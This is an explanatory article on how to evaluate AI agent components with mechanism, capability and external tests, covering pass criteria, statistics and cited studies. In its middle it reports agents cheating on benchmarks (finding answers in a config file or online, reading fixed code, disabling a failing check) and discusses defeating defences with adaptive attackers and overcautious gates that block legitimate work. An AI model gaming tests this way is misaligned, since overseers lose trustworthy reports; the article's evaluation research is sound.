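*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports a case where the order of events matters more than who wrote the scenarios. The system examines each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it for review. It gave the expected verdict on 95.0% of Yang's own 300 scenarios and on 96.7% of 630 independently constructed ones. The second set covers ordinary development work, riskier operations, dangerous commands and disguised commands.

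Yang evaluated the system on the 630 scenarios after patching the rules, so does not claim a "zero-shot" result, meaning one on cases that played no part in development. The 96.7% score measures how well the patched rules fit this corpus. It does not establish that the system does as well on other people's cases as on its author's. Only a score from before the patch, or from a new corpus after it, could show how the rules handle unfamiliar commands.

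Four optional rules recognise made-up web domains that occur in the benchmark, and switching them on raises the internal accuracy figure to 97.0%. Yang reports the score without them as the main result because the rules have no use in a real deployment.

### Testing against an attacker

AgentTrust was about 93% accurate on disguised commands. Such a figure is useful for accidental errors, because an agent's mistakes do not depend on the defence. An attacker, however, can look for the cases the defence gets wrong and use only those. Yang designed AgentTrust mainly for accidental harm and common disguises, so its accuracy on a fixed list is little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who studies it.

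Testing a defence against attackers who adapt requires people or programs that know how the defence works and can change their approach after each response. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences which passed their developers' own tests failed against such attackers. If the testers don't know the design, a pass may only mean that they didn't have time to work it out.

The evaluators should state what the testers knew, what they could control, what counted as a success and how much effort they were allowed. For the memory module, they might give two testers the source code, let them write bug reports but not edit the saved notes, and allow 300 attempts over one week. If the programme uses AI to search, the evaluators should also state its compute budget.

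The result holds only for that effort. Suppose none of the 300 attempts succeeds, and treat them as independent attempts with the same chance of success p. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a p of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Adaptive attempts are not really independent, since each one teaches the attacker something, so even the 1% is not a safe upper limit for someone with more time. "No success in 300 attempts by two testers with the source code" is a claim the evidence supports, while "resistant to attack" is not.

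Evaluators can learn more by reporting results at several levels of effort. If they keep finding new failures as they increase the effort, they have no reason to think they have found them all. When the failure rate is low, they also need to test the module on legitimate requests, because a module that refuses everything would resist every attack.

### When the external test is wrong

Outsiders also make mistakes when they design tests. In some AgentDojo banking tasks, the success condition was already true before the system did anything. For example, if a task asks for a monthly payment of $50 and the account already has one, a check of the account will pass even if the system does nothing. Wang compared the conditions before and after each run and reported those that were already true separately from completed work. The idle run in the third step would catch such tasks.

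The expected result can also be wrong. One of the 30 engineering cases described a rebuilt bracket as a valid repair. The bracket is 120 mm long and has a hole with a radius of 3.2 mm centred at 115 mm, so the distance from the hole to the edge is

120 − 115 − 3.2 = 1.8 mm

The requirement was at least 4 mm. The system wrongly accepted the bracket because one component checked for the warning in the wrong place and took its absence to mean the bracket was acceptable. The case author had also wrongly accepted the bracket, so the test recorded a match.

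When Wang and colleagues repaired the system, it correctly rejected the bracket, and the number of matches with the expected results fell from 25 to 24. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the repair made the system worse. The group's rule was to examine the design whenever the system and the expected result disagreed, without assuming either was right. This case suggests also checking a sample of the designs on which they agreed.

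Tests in coding benchmarks often check too little. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be carefully screened, and 93 professional developers had reviewed the tasks it was drawn from. Yao and colleagues audited it together with SWE-bench Pro and three newer benchmarks whose makers had tried to avoid weak tests. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed the benchmarks' own tests, their tool refuted 1,545 (34.4%) with a test that the correct repair passes and the agent's repair fails. Across all 8,862 attempts, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

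These figures pool five benchmarks, so they are not error rates for SWE-bench Verified or Pro alone. AI agents wrote and reviewed the new tests, and a reviewer may sometimes treat something as required when the task description leaves it open. The audit covers only solutions that passed, so it can lower a score but never raise one. Finding correct solutions that a benchmark wrongly rejected requires a different audit.

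Each new test targets a weakness in one solution, which could make a comparison unfair. If evaluators audited only the agent with the memory module, it would face a harder test than the baseline. Yao and colleagues describe a cheaper version of their tool that also reduces this problem. It audits a random sample of solutions and runs every confirmed test on all the other solutions to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

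A sound test can still give a misleading result if the agent finds the answer while taking it. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, calls this solution contamination. Unlike contamination of the training data, it can affect tasks created after the model was trained. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles that each hide a secret string, CAISI found one of the answers in a configuration file that the agents could access. Agents using GPT-5 also found published solutions to other puzzles online three times, and an agent using o3 did so once.

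SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because its bugs come from real projects that have since fixed them. CAISI gave agents internet access so that they could install the software a task needed. In 2 of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code that contained the fix. In another five, o4-mini passed without a general fix, in one case by switching off the check that the bug had triggered.

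Successful cheating of this kind was rare on most of the centre's benchmarks, and two tasks out of 498 change a score by less than half a percentage point. But attempts were much more common than successes, and the figures include only cases that an AI log reader flagged and a person confirmed. More capable agents may also be better at finding what the evaluators left behind. Before the first run on the memory module, the evaluators could install the required software, cut off the internet, delete each repository's later history, and search the remaining files for the answers.

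## How the three results are combined into a pass criterion

After the three tests, the evaluators have three results and one decision to make. They could turn each result into a score s, multiply it by a weight w, and accept the memory module if the total reaches a threshold T:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ ≥ T

Under a conjunctive criterion, each score has its own threshold t, and the module must reach all of them:

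s₁ ≥ t₁ and s₂ ≥ t₂ and s₃ ≥ t₃

A weighted average lets a high score make up for a low one. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, the weights are equal and the pass threshold T is 60. A module that scores 95 on mechanism, 90 on capability and 10 on the external test averages 65, so it passes.

Averaging the results is reasonable when users would trade one quality for another, such as speed for cost, and no single low score would make the system unacceptable. It is also reasonable for ranking candidates that have already passed every gate. A conjunctive criterion suits a decision that depends on several claims all being true. The case for merging the memory module depends on three such claims, that it works as described, helps the agent, and does no serious harm on other people's repositories. Stronger evidence for the first two does little to support the third.

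A weighted score can also contain hidden gates, because any criterion worth more points than a project can lose and still pass is compulsory. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a method for developing software with AI in which a project must score 90 out of 100 on ten criteria before design begins. Two of the criteria carry 15 points each, so a project that scores zero on either can reach at most 85. The developer's confirmation that the AI has understood the problem carries only 10 points, so a project could reach 90 without it. Moreira therefore makes the confirmation a separate requirement.

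### Recursia's acceptance rule

Recursia is a system in which a coding agent repairs the software that controls a robot arm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, divide this software into tools, skills, handoffs from one skill to the next, and verifiers that check whether a step succeeded. The language model stays the same throughout. After a failed task, the agent looks for the first thing that went wrong and proposes a change to the shared code. Recursia accepts the change only if

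G ∧ U ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". G stands for the generality checks, U for the mechanism tests, and R for a gate that compares the changed software with the previous version.

The generality checks inspect the code for shortcuts, such as the name of a benchmark task or a branch that runs only for one object. A geometric constant needs a documented source, such as the robot's calibration. These checks are not an external test, because they don't run the software on new cases. Code that mentions no task by name can still fail on every unfamiliar task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the automated checks don't establish generality.

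The mechanism tests depend on what the agent changed. If it changed how the robot recognises objects, the evaluators can replay recorded images. If it changed how the arm moves, they have to run the new code, because a recording of the old movement can't show what the new controller would do. A new tool must also handle requests it does not support.

For the last gate, both versions of the software start from identical states. The changed version must achieve a net gain of at least two successes on the development set and one on a separate selection set. It may lose at most one earlier success per task in each of these sets, and at most one in each of two regression sets. An evaluator then inspects the new successes to confirm that the robot completed the task, and reviews the new regression failures.

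The required gains are small enough to occur by chance. If a change made no real difference, but four development results and five selection results flipped at random, it would achieve both gains about 16% of the time. The limits on losses and the inspection would catch some of these cases. The gate therefore makes false acceptance less likely, but does not keep it below a stated rate.

### Two changes that Recursia rejected

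In the ninth iteration, the agent changed how the arm lowers a book into a narrow opening. The robot had been keeping hold of the book because it was out of line with the opening, and the change reduced these cases from eight to two in development. But the robot inserted the book in only one of ten development trials, up from none, and in none of ten selection trials. Recursia required a gain of two successes in development and one in selection, so it rejected the change. The repair had mostly removed one fault but exposed others in how the arm arrived, made contact and gripped. A scoring system that gave partial credit for repairing a mechanism could have accepted it.

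The eleventh iteration was a more difficult case. Successes rose from 2 to 3 out of 50 in development and from 7 to 11 out of 50 in selection, so the combined total rose from 9 to 14. On one task, placing an object in a basket, the selection score stayed at 5 out of 10 because the robot gained two successes and lost two others. Recursia allowed only one loss per task, so it rejected the change.

A criterion based on the average would have accepted the change, and it is hard to say which decision would have been right. If results vary between runs, two gains and two losses on ten starting states could easily be chance, and Recursia may have discarded a real improvement. If the losses were real, accepting the change would have broken something that used to work. Running both versions several more times on those four states would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

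### Recursia's trials on new tasks

After the improvement process, Chen and colleagues froze the software and tested it on LIBERO-Pro Long, a simulated benchmark from other researchers. The benchmark has ten long tasks, each with 50 starting states. Recursia succeeded in 28.4% of trials when the objects started in different positions and in 53.4% when the task itself changed. ASPIRE, an earlier system, scored 5.8 and 15.1 percentage points lower.

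The lead may be smaller. In a separate series of tests, the software scored only 23.2% and 43.4% after its eighteenth and last recorded iteration, and the paper does not explain the difference. With those scores, Recursia would lead by 0.6 and 5.1 points. The comparison also uses ASPIRE's published results, and the two systems planned their grasps with different software. Chen and colleagues warn that freezing the code doesn't prove nobody saw the evaluation tasks during development, and the protocol for a related comparison records earlier exposure to one of the scenes.

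The developers also tested three tasks on a real robot arm, ten times each. Recursia succeeded in 20 of 30 trials, while a system that kept its lessons in a written document succeeded in 8. Eight of the twelve extra successes came from one task, which was to put a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl. The three tasks combined familiar actions in new ways, but the developers designed them and judged success by hand, so they are weaker external evidence than the simulated tasks.

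The rule G ∧ U ∧ R determined which changes to keep. These trials are not part of that rule and came afterwards, testing the finished software as a whole. If Recursia had used the new tasks to judge every change, those tasks would have become development tests. Evaluators who want an external gate should therefore apply it once, to the version they intend to release.

### Where other systems place their gates

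Vestrum (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026), a system that improves the software around an existing agent, also rejects some changes before running anything. It uses a language model and a text search to find proposals that copy facts from the development tasks. For a task on identifying cells in microscope slides, the language model rejected 5 of 19 proposals for this reason. Vestrum then tests the remaining changes together.

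On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of software tasks, Vestrum accepts a bundle of changes to the coding agent Claude Code only if it meets three conditions. With the bundle, the agent must pass checks that it otherwise fails on every run, still pass every check it already passed on tasks of another kind, and cost less than 1.5 times as much per task. Vestrum also examines whether each change had any effect during the runs, but uses this only to revise the bundle. Because acceptance depends on the bundle's measured performance, an accepted bundle can contain a change that contributes nothing. Recursia's separate mechanism tests are meant to prevent this.

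On eight held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, the improved agent passed 70.3% of the checks, up from 63.7%, at almost the same cost. Its score rose on four tasks and fell on none. Neither version passed every check on any task, so this is evidence of partial progress, not of more completed tasks.

Agentic Behavior Engineering, a method for company agents that must follow written policies, arranges its tests in four tiers. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes them as follows:

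1. Tests of the ordinary code around the model, with prepared responses in place of the model's own.
2. A replay of 5% to 15% of the test cases, always including every safety case. Any breach blocks the change.
3. The full set of cases, with simulated conversations and adversarial inputs.
4. A comparison with the current version on a protected set of cases that experts have labelled.

The tiers cover parts of all three claims, but the fourth tier isn't necessarily external, because its protected cases can come from the company's own experts. An agent must pass every safety case on each of three to five repeated runs, while a rule about ordinary quality might require only 95% of cases to pass on every run.

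Song illustrates the method with an invented agent that approves product reviews. A new prompt raises its overall score from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of 20 privacy cases, so the second tier blocks the change. The category counts add up to 95.5% rather than 93.5%, which makes the average even more misleading. Because the numbers are invented, they show how the rule works but are not evidence of how often it helps.

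AgentStripes combines gates with a weighted score. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, rate how well an agent is engineered on eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes. Forty features, such as a limit on how long the agent can run, contribute to a score, and each gate sets a highest level that the agent can reach without meeting its condition. The result is

final level = min(level earned by the score, limit set by the gates)

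Naik and colleagues use gates for weaknesses that strength elsewhere cannot offset, and let other features compensate for one another. For example, an agent whose score earns four stripes gets only two if nobody has demonstrated its safety behaviour in actual runs.

The model's developers applied it to 30 public agents, and the gates determined the level of 29. In 11 of these, a gate was undecided because the judges had not seen the files they needed. The model reports such cases as a range, so a missing test counts neither as a pass nor as a proven failure. Changing the weights and other settings within plausible limits altered the level of at most one agent, while relaxing the safety threshold altered the levels of 13. The thresholds therefore affect the levels far more than the weights do, but the developers set them by judgement and have not validated them. They also say that a level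 is not meant to decide whether to accept an agent for deployment.

### Why the mechanism test comes first

If a bug makes the memory module's lookup return random notes, a capability test measures the effect of random notes. The result would tell the developers little about whether memory helps, and they would have to repeat the test after fixing the bug.

Moreira used this reasoning to decide what to test first about IACDM. The method has an AI criticise a software design through 19 "lenses", each meant to find a different kind of fault. If the lenses had found the same faults, Moreira would have had to redesign the method, and a comparison with ordinary prompting would have measured a version about to be replaced. In twelve projects, every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found. No one has yet tested whether IACDM produces better software, so the example supports only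 the order of testing.

Moreira also cites Boehm's estimate from the 1980s that a defect costs about ten times as much to correct with each phase of development that passes before anyone finds it. That estimate predates AI coding tools and may not hold for them, but the argument for running cheap tests first doesn't depend on it. If tests cost c₁, c₂ and c₃, a share p₁ of candidates pass the first, and a share p₂ of those pass the second, the average cost per candidate is

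c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

Suppose a mechanism test takes 2 hours and 50% of candidates pass, a capability test takes 20 hours and 40% pass, and an external test takes 40 hours and 50% pass. If the results are independent and testing stops at the first failure, testing in that order takes 20 hours per candidate on average. The reverse order takes about 50 hours.

Under a conjunctive criterion, a candidate must pass all three tests, so their order doesn't affect which candidates are accepted. It does affect the total cost, which is lowest when the tests are run in increasing order of c / (1 − p), where c is the cost of testing one candidate and p is the proportion that pass. This ratio is the cost per rejected candidate, so an expensive test can come early if it rejects nearly every candidate. In this example, only one candidate in five reaches the external test, which also helps keep its cases unfamiliar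 to the developers.

### Error rates when every test must pass

A test at level α passes a false claim with probability at most α, which evaluators often set to 5%. Suppose they test all three claims at this level and accept the module only if every test passes. If the external claim is false, they can accept the module only when the external test wrongly passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. Requiring the other two tests to pass cannot raise that probability. The same argument works for each claim, so the chance of accepting a module when any claim is false is at most α, however the results are correlated.

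Evaluators therefore don't need a stricter level for each test just because there are three. They would if a single pass were enough for acceptance, because with three false claims and independent tests, at least one claim would pass 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time. If the developers submit 20 unrelated modules that each have one false claim and pass the other tests, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%.

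Requiring a system to pass all three tests makes good systems fail more often. The power of a test is the chance that a system passes it when the claim being tested is true by a stated amount. If three independent tests each have 90% power, a system for which all three claims are true passes them all only 73% of the time (0.9³). If the tests are correlated, this figure can be anywhere between 70% and 90%. To reach 90% power overall, each independent test would need about 96.5% power, which would take roughly 40% more tasks for a test that compares average success.

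For tests that count failures, the calculation used for the 300 attempted attacks has a simple approximation. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

In Song's example, the baseline agent passed all 20 privacy cases, five times each. If the 100 runs were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3%. But runs of the same case tend to agree, and counting only the 20 cases gives a bound of about 15%. An agent that passes 100% of safety cases could therefore still have a substantial failure rate.

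### A worked decision

Suppose the evaluators of the memory module set three rules before testing. The mechanism test passes if the upper bound on the failure rate is below 2%. The capability test passes if the lower bound on the gain is above zero. The external test passes if the lower bound on the change on unfamiliar repositories is above −5 percentage points. The evaluators chose this non-inferiority margin because they want to rule out a serious loss but do not require a gain.

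They calculate each lower bound by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the measured change, with the paired formula used for the capability test. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. The results, which are invented, are:

| Test | Result | 95% bound | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0 failures in 200 trials | Failure rate at most 1.5% | Below 2% | Pass |
| Capability | 300 tasks, 48 won and 24 lost: +8.0 points | At least +3.4 points | Above 0 | Pass |
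| External | 150 tasks, 12 won and 15 lost: −2.0 points | At least −7.7 points | Above −5 | Fail |

The conjunction rejects the module. The average of the two changes is +3.0 points, so a rule that accepts any positive average would merge it. A rule that accounts for uncertainty could also merge it. If the evaluators pool all 450 tasks, the larger capability test outweighs the external one, so the gain is 4.7 points and its lower bound is about 1 point above zero.

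Suppose the module's true effect is a gain of 8 points on the developers' kind of task and a loss of 6 on unfamiliar repositories. In repeated tests of this size, the average of the two changes would be positive about two-thirds of the time, but the module would pass the external gate less than 3% of the time.

Passing the module because its external loss is not statistically significant would also be a mistake. Twelve wins and 15 losses are compatible with no effect (a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.70), but also with a loss of 7 points, which the evaluators had declared too large. A small test often misses a real difference, so a team that treated "no significant difference" as a pass could get almost any module accepted by testing it on very few tasks.

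The external test in this example is too small. If the module made no difference on unfamiliar repositories, and the same share of tasks changed result, it would fail this gate about 58% of the time. To give such a module a 90% chance of passing, the evaluators would need about 620 tasks. They should report that they haven't ruled out an unacceptable loss, not that they have found one. They may plan a larger test, but they shouldn't keep adding tasks and recalculating the bound until the module passes, because each recalculation gives a bad module another chance to pass.

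### Fixing the thresholds before the results

If the evaluators could move the margin to −8 after seeing a lower bound of −7.7, the module would pass and the error limit would be meaningless. They should therefore write down the bounds, the margins and who may override the outcome when they decide on the scoring.

AgentStripes shows how much a later change to the rules can affect the outcome. Naik and colleagues revised the rules after seeing their first results, partly to handle gates that the judges could not assess. With the same ratings, the number of agents with zero stripes rose from 0 to 9, while the number with one stripe fell from 26 to 20 and the number with two fell from 4 to 1. Naik and colleagues disclose this, treat the 30 agents as a development sample and propose a separate validation study.

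Systems that improve themselves repeatedly need a further rule about who can change the thresholds. Recursia fixes its panels and criteria at the start of each iteration but allows them to change between iterations. This keeps the comparison between a candidate and its parent fair, but acceptance in one iteration may not mean the same as acceptance in another. Vestrum sets its criteria for each benchmark before the search begins. Song forbids an optimiser to change the criteria that determine its own score, so requirements change only through a separate approval process.

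The non-inferiority margin should be the largest loss that users would accept in return for the module's benefits, and should not be widened to make the test affordable. Losses can build up when each accepted version becomes the next baseline. Four changes that each lose 4 points could all pass a sufficiently large test with a margin of 5, leaving the agent 16 points worse. Comparing every candidate with one fixed earlier version, as well as with the current one, prevents this.

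### Accepting a system for a limited scope

The memory module's capability result is sound for tasks like those in the capability test. The developers could therefore propose to merge the module for their own repositories and leave it switched off elsewhere. This narrower claim would not need the external result, provided the software enforces the restriction.

One proposed change in Vestrum added reference notes to every task. Parashar and colleagues refused it after a task that was not a repair task lost a check, then accepted it for repair tasks only. This is sensible because Vestrum assigns tasks to kinds before anyone proposes a change, and does not redefine the kinds to suit a proposal.

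The evidence is much weaker if the evaluators choose the scope after looking at the results. Suppose they divide the external tasks into six types of repository and accept the module for any type on which it passes a test at the 5% level. If the claim is false for all six types, the module still has about a 26% chance of passing on at least one. The evaluators should either name the possible scopes beforehand and correct for how many there are, or test the chosen scope on new tasks.

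### The objection that useful systems fail

A criterion that requires a system to pass every gate can become too strict as gates are added. A good system that passes each of ten independent gates 90% of the time passes all ten only 35% of the time. A requirement of no failures also gets harder to meet as the test grows. A system that fails once in a thousand runs on average would complete 200 independent runs without a failure 82% of the time, but 1,000 runs only 37% of the time. Larger safety tests should therefore allow a few failures, with a bound on the failure rate, unless a single failure would be serious enough to reject the system.

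Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured the effect of gates in a simulation of a robot arm that received six rounds of upgrades. Without gates, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, and the rate of unsafe upgrades going into use reached 60% by the last round. With gates, it completed 67.4%, which is 5.5 points lower, and no unsafe upgrade went into use. The researchers designed some of the upgrades to be harmful, so the 60% does not estimate how often ordinary upgrades are unsafe.

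Whether such a cost is worthwhile depends on what a wrong decision would do. Let q be the probability that all the claims are true, B the benefit of accepting the system if they are, and L the loss from accepting it if they are not. Acceptance is worthwhile on average when

qB > (1 − q)L

If L equals B, a probability just above 50% is enough. If L is nine times B, the evaluators need a probability above 90%. The loss is smaller if the developers can switch the memory module off after a bad week, but they should check that they can undo the change. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, returning to the earlier version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where an upgrade's behaviour drifted after deployment.

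## What it means when the three tests disagree

If the memory module must pass all three tests and fails any of them, the developers still have to decide whether to repair it, test it again or drop it. Knowing which tests it passed and failed helps them decide, because a module that works but doesn't help the agent needs a different repair from one that helps only on familiar repositories.

### Checking that the results conflict

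A pass and a failure don't always contradict each other. In the worked decision, the module gained 8 points on the developers' kind of task and lost 2 on unfamiliar repositories. The standard errors of these changes are 2.8 and 3.5 points, so the standard error of the gap between them is

√(2.8² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.5

The gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. The module probably helps less on unfamiliar repositories, though perhaps only slightly. With a third as many external tasks and the same proportions of wins and losses, the interval would have included zero, and the developers might not have concluded that the tests disagreed.

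Two tests can also disagree because they use different oracles to decide whether a system passed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 customer service conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. In only 56.2% of conversations did the benchmark's scoring of the final database agree with a language model that judged the transcript. The language model gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations, so asking it again would not have revealed the disagreement.

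Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The judge passed all 11, but the benchmark's scoring failed them, as did a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. A stronger judge passed six. When Im gave it the airline's or shop's policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that Im and the colleague had labelled fully correct.

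If the memory module's capability test used such a judge and its external test used executable tests, the judge alone could explain the disagreement. The evaluators can check this by scoring both sets of runs with both the judge and the executable tests.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, recommend looking for faults in the test before looking for them in the system. They check for outages, then for errors in the test software, then for a metric on which an idle agent does well, and then for random variation. In their own tests of translating database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, one network outage appeared as 109 failed translations. They argue that a faulty test can look like any fault in the system, but that a fault in the system can't look like a faulty test. The second claim is too strong, since an agent that crashes the test machine can look like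 a faulty test, but these checks are usually quick enough to run first.

### The mechanism works but the agent does no better

The module may rarely provide anything useful, the agent may not need its help on these tasks, or gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others. The gain f × d may also be too small for the test to detect. Logs from the capability test show how often the agent used a note, which tasks both versions always solved or always failed, and on which tasks the agent did worse with the module.

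If the module rarely acts, the evaluators can supply the input it needs. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) did this in *Where Reliability Lives*, using a simulated mining settlement where saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night and a tribunal determines why the faces collapsed. The tribunal can consult the inhabitants' beliefs. When it had full physical evidence, hiding those beliefs raised its correct verdicts from 70 to 75 out of 102, so access to them seemed to make its verdicts less accurate.

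A belief that names the culprit requires an eyewitness, and the tribunal had no eyewitness evidence of sabotage in any of the 253 runs. When the researchers added a truthful witness, access to beliefs helped the tribunal name the saboteur in 9 of 11 simulated histories, and none of the names were wrong. Access to beliefs can therefore help when there is a truthful witness, but whether it will help in practice depends on how often such witnesses exist, which the experiment did not measure.

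Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, reports a tie with a less obvious cause. Praxa is a harness, the software through which a model plans and acts. Creadore added planning, self-checking, rollback and recovery to an agent, then ran the original and modified versions three times each on 12 Terminal-Bench tasks. The new parts ran, with 13 rollbacks and 42 rounds of checking, but each version passed 17 of 36 attempts. The modified version used 37% more input tokens.

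The two versions tied because one task went from no passes to two, while two others each lost one. The published figures imply that both versions always solved three of the remaining tasks and never solved four, so most tasks showed no difference. The versions also ran one after the other with different build settings. The tie is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on other tasks.

Creadore suggests that checking used part of the budget, and that the checker may have repeated the agent's mistakes because both used the same model. Running the new parts separately would show which ones help. Evaluators could test the second explanation by using a different model as the checker and keeping everything else fixed.

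### Gates that reject legitimate changes

Im's study also tested gates that could do harm elsewhere. A language model checked each change to the database before the agent made it. In the strictest version, the agent could revise a rejected change, but if the revisions also failed, the gate blocked the change and ended the conversation.

Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline conversations but only 2 of 240 retail ones. The gates therefore had almost nothing to prevent in the retail tasks, but they could still block any legitimate change.

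Im compared the strictest version against having no gates in eight tests, covering two domains, two models and two measures. None of the differences was significant after a Holm correction, which reduces the risk of a chance finding across several tests. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

The strongest trend was toward worse decisions with the gates. In retail conversations, GPT-4.1 correctly decided whether to change the database only without the gates in 17 runs and only with them in 4. The p-value was 0.030 before correction and 0.240 after it (0.030 × 8), so this trend is at most a reason to investigate.

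The traces showed that the verifier, the model that checks the changes, received incomplete evidence. It received only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages, or of the last eight if the 20 together exceeded 6,000 characters. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a message. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the status had been cut off, and the gate ended the conversation. In another, the evidence left out the messages that established the customer's identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

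The retail tools returned more than 800 characters in 59.4% of their results, compared with 27.5% for the airline tools. This fits the trend, but Im traced the flaw in only two conversations and did not rerun the test with a repaired verifier. The next test would run the same tasks with the complete record. If the losses disappeared, the shortened record caused them. If they remained, the verifier's judgement or the way the agent responds to a rejection would be a more likely cause.

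These gates would have passed a mechanism test that used short messages, because they intercepted changes and blocked them. When a part passes its mechanism test but does not help, evaluators should repeat the test with inputs from the tasks that failed with the part in place. Reddy and colleagues' programmed checks raised an airline agent's success on the same benchmark, so Im's result does not settle whether gates help in general.

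### The agent does better but the mechanism does not work

Suppose the memory module's lookup returns unrelated notes, yet the agent solves 8 more tasks per hundred. The gain may come from a longer prompt, extra model calls, more time or a side effect. In the 25-module audit, for example, one memory module reset a shared random number generator. The mechanism test may also have missed the way the module works, so that test needs a positive control.

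A placebo control separates the content of the notes from everything else that the module brings. In a drug trial, a placebo looks like the drug but lacks its active ingredient. For the memory module, the placebo adds the same number of notes, with the same length and format and at the same point in the task, but takes them from unrelated work. The evaluators then run the baseline, the placebo and the module on the same tasks:

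module − baseline = (placebo − baseline) + (module − placebo)

If the success rates are 50%, 56% and 58%, six of the eight percentage points gained come from something other than the notes' content. The developers might get those six points more cheaply by letting the agent think longer.

The placebo has to match whatever else might explain the gain. Notes of equal length control for the length of the prompt, but not for extra model calls. If the module calls the model to summarise its notes, the placebo must make the same calls and discard the summaries. Unrelated notes can also mislead the agent, which would make the real notes look better than they are. A placebo score below the baseline suggests this may have happened, so evaluators need to test the real notes, the placebo and the baseline.

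A control can also be too weak to be informative. Grynets and colleagues compared a system that classifies messages with a keyword rule that scored zero. They acknowledge that this control met their formal requirement but that they learned almost nothing from it. A placebo that adds one blank line to the prompt would not show whether a page of text helps the agent.

Comparing the module with the placebo often requires many tasks. If 24% of tasks change result, as in the worked capability test, a 2-point difference needs about 2,300 tasks before its 95% interval excludes zero.

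When the lookup is already broken, the developers can use the broken module as an approximate placebo and compare it with a repaired version, since both add notes and use similar resources. If the repaired module does no better, the notes' content probably does not explain the original gain.

A system can also pass a capability test because the score doesn't measure what was damaged. In another experiment, Marsden and colleagues removed the records the tribunal used to see whether a warning sign had appeared suddenly. The tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and was just as decisive, so a team that measured only how many cases it settled would have seen no loss. But false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 verdicts. The fault also showed in the mechanism's trace, where the count of sudden alarms fell from 35 to 0.

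### The gain disappears on external cases

The developers may have overfitted the module to their own tasks, the new repositories may differ in a way that matters, or the external test may be faulty. Evaluators should rule out a faulty test first, using the reference solution and the idle agent.

To separate the other two causes, outsiders can write new tasks for the developers' own repositories. The setting then stays the same while the cases change. With invented gains, the results might look like this:

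| Developers' tasks | New tasks, familiar repositories | New tasks, unfamiliar repositories | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | +1 | −2 | The developers overfitted the module to their tasks |
| +8 | +7 | −2 | The unfamiliar repositories differ in a way that matters |

In the second row, the gain falls by 10 points, 1 when the tasks change and 9 when the repositories change. Each fall needs its own uncertainty interval, because a 1-point fall could easily be chance. The evaluators can then vary one feature of the repositories at a time, such as the programming language or the build system, to find out which one matters.

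Grynets and colleagues found that a gain can depend on the model as well as the tasks. They rewrote the instructions for classifying messages and tested both versions five times on the same 40 cases with three models. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the weakest model and did not change with the strongest. It fell by 3.4 points with the third, which they discount because of random variation. They conclude that the rewrite compensated for a weak model's difficulty following the original instructions. A memory module could likewise stop helping when the developers upgrade the model, even if it was not overfitted to particular bugs.

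An external test may also fail because of the machine that runs it. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) describes software that controls how agents use tools, and reports one pair of runs on a repair task. In one run, the software tested the code after each edit and gave the agent the results. That agent passed the hidden check and the tests of the affected code, while the agent without this feedback failed both. But the project's full test suite failed in both runs. In the run with feedback, the failures included four tests unrelated to the repair, and their error messages pointed to configuration or input/output problems on the machine.

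Yu had required every test in the full suite to pass, so both runs counted as failures. Running the suite on the original code in the same environment would show whether those four tests already failed. Yu proposes recording existing failures before future runs and counting only new ones, but does not apply the new rule to the existing pair. Even if the result were undisputed, one pair of runs could show only that the feedback ran, since the agent might have found the repair by chance.

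### Reporting the results separately

Creadore keeps such results apart in a claim-evidence matrix, with a row for each part of the system or line of study and a column for each kind of evidence. The columns run from written rules and local tests, through controlled experiments, benchmark results and permission to serve users, to outcomes in real use. Each entry applies to a named version, and evidence in one row does not count towards another. Praxa's 1,027 passing unit tests therefore cannot make up for the Terminal-Bench tie, which came from a different version.

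The matrix also limits the conclusions from a comparison on Praxa's own fixtures. Two ways of coordinating agents each completed all 180 trials, so the test could not show which produced better work. Only 30 of the 180 trials used a model. The newer design used 37% fewer tokens, which supports a claim about efficiency on those fixtures. Creadore also ran this comparison after several rounds of debugging, so the fixtures were already familiar.

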